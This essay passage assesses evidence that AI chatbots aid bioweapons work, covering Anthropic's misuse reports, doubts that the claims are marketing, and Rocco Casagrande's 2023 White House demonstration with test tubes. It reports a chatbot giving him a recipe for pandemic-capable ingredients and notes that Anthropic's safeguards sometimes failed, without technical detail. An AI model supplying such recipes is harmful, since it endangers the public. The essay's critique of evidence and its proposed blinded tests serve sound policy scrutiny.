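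These writers disagree less than they seem to, and could all be right, because they are discussing different actors. Wilke doubts that AI will produce a supervirus, Jetelina stresses how much laboratory work any attacker would face, and Anthropic's cases concern professionals who already have laboratories. On motive, David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to do it. Transformer adds that those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources.

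Jetelina, too, asked whether talk of doom was marketing meant to raise share prices. She did not know, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company was planning to sell shares that autumn. The planned sale is a good reason to want independent evidence, but marketing only partly explains the September report, because a company advertising its safeguards would not normally describe how often they failed. Marketing explains the June letter even less well, because the DNA companies that signed it were asking Congress to regulate their own sales.

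*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes a social-media user with a stronger complaint, that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The public could not verify them. Weber and at least one other expert had read Anthropic's report, but that is different from examining the conversations it summarised. Anthropic had good reasons not to publish those conversations, but it could have let an independent reviewer read a random sample and state publicly whether the summaries were fair.

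### A box of test tubes at the White House

Private demonstrations are one way to convince officials without publishing anything. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed officials at the White House on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

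This was an excellent way to get attention, because an official who has read forty memos about AI will remember the one with the box. It also showed that the materials are small and look ordinary, which a probability cannot convey. Only the people in the room learned any details, and they had good reason not to share them.

The demonstration was weak evidence. Officials could see that Casagrande had a box of test tubes, but they could not tell what was in them, whether the recipe was correct, or whether anyone could have followed it. The condition "if assembled correctly" covers most of what the novice trial later tested with harmless tasks, and about 95% of those novices failed. The demonstration also could not show how much AI helps a beginner, because Casagrande, a weapons inspector with a biochemistry degree, might have chosen the same ingredients without a chatbot and would have noticed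 if it made a mistake.

Suppose a man shows the Minister of Agriculture a plank and some rope, and says a chatbot told him how to make a crop circle with them. The minister learns that the equipment is cheap and portable, but not whether the chatbot's method works, whether the man already knew it, or how many other people would manage it. She has learned very little about AI if he has been making crop circles professionally for twenty years.

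Officials could have learned more by asking for the full conversation with the chatbot and having a government virologist grade it. They could also have asked a scientist who had never seen the recipe to compile a list using only books and the internet, then compared that list with the chatbot's. Neither check would have required anyone to assemble anything. Anthropic's private briefings in 2023 had the same limitation.

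The public learned of the box in August 2024, roughly a year later. On Bloomberg Law's page, non-subscribers could read only the opening paragraphs, which mention the box, the "deadly recipe" and the possible pandemic. Secrecy had kept the recipe from circulating but had not prevented the attention hazard, because people who wished to do harm could read that a weapons inspector thought chatbots useful for the purpose. Everyone else was given an alarming image with no success rate or comparison for context.

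A private demonstration is useful when the evidence itself is hazardous, but it should include a test whose outcome the presenter does not control. Officials could choose a harmless laboratory project on the day and ask ten science graduates to write plans for it, five using the chatbot and five using only the internet. A government biologist could mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Ten people are too few to measure uplift, and written plans don't test practical skill, but the officials would at least see some failures. Afterwards they could publish the two groups' scores and the biologist's name, so that the first public account of the briefing included a result.
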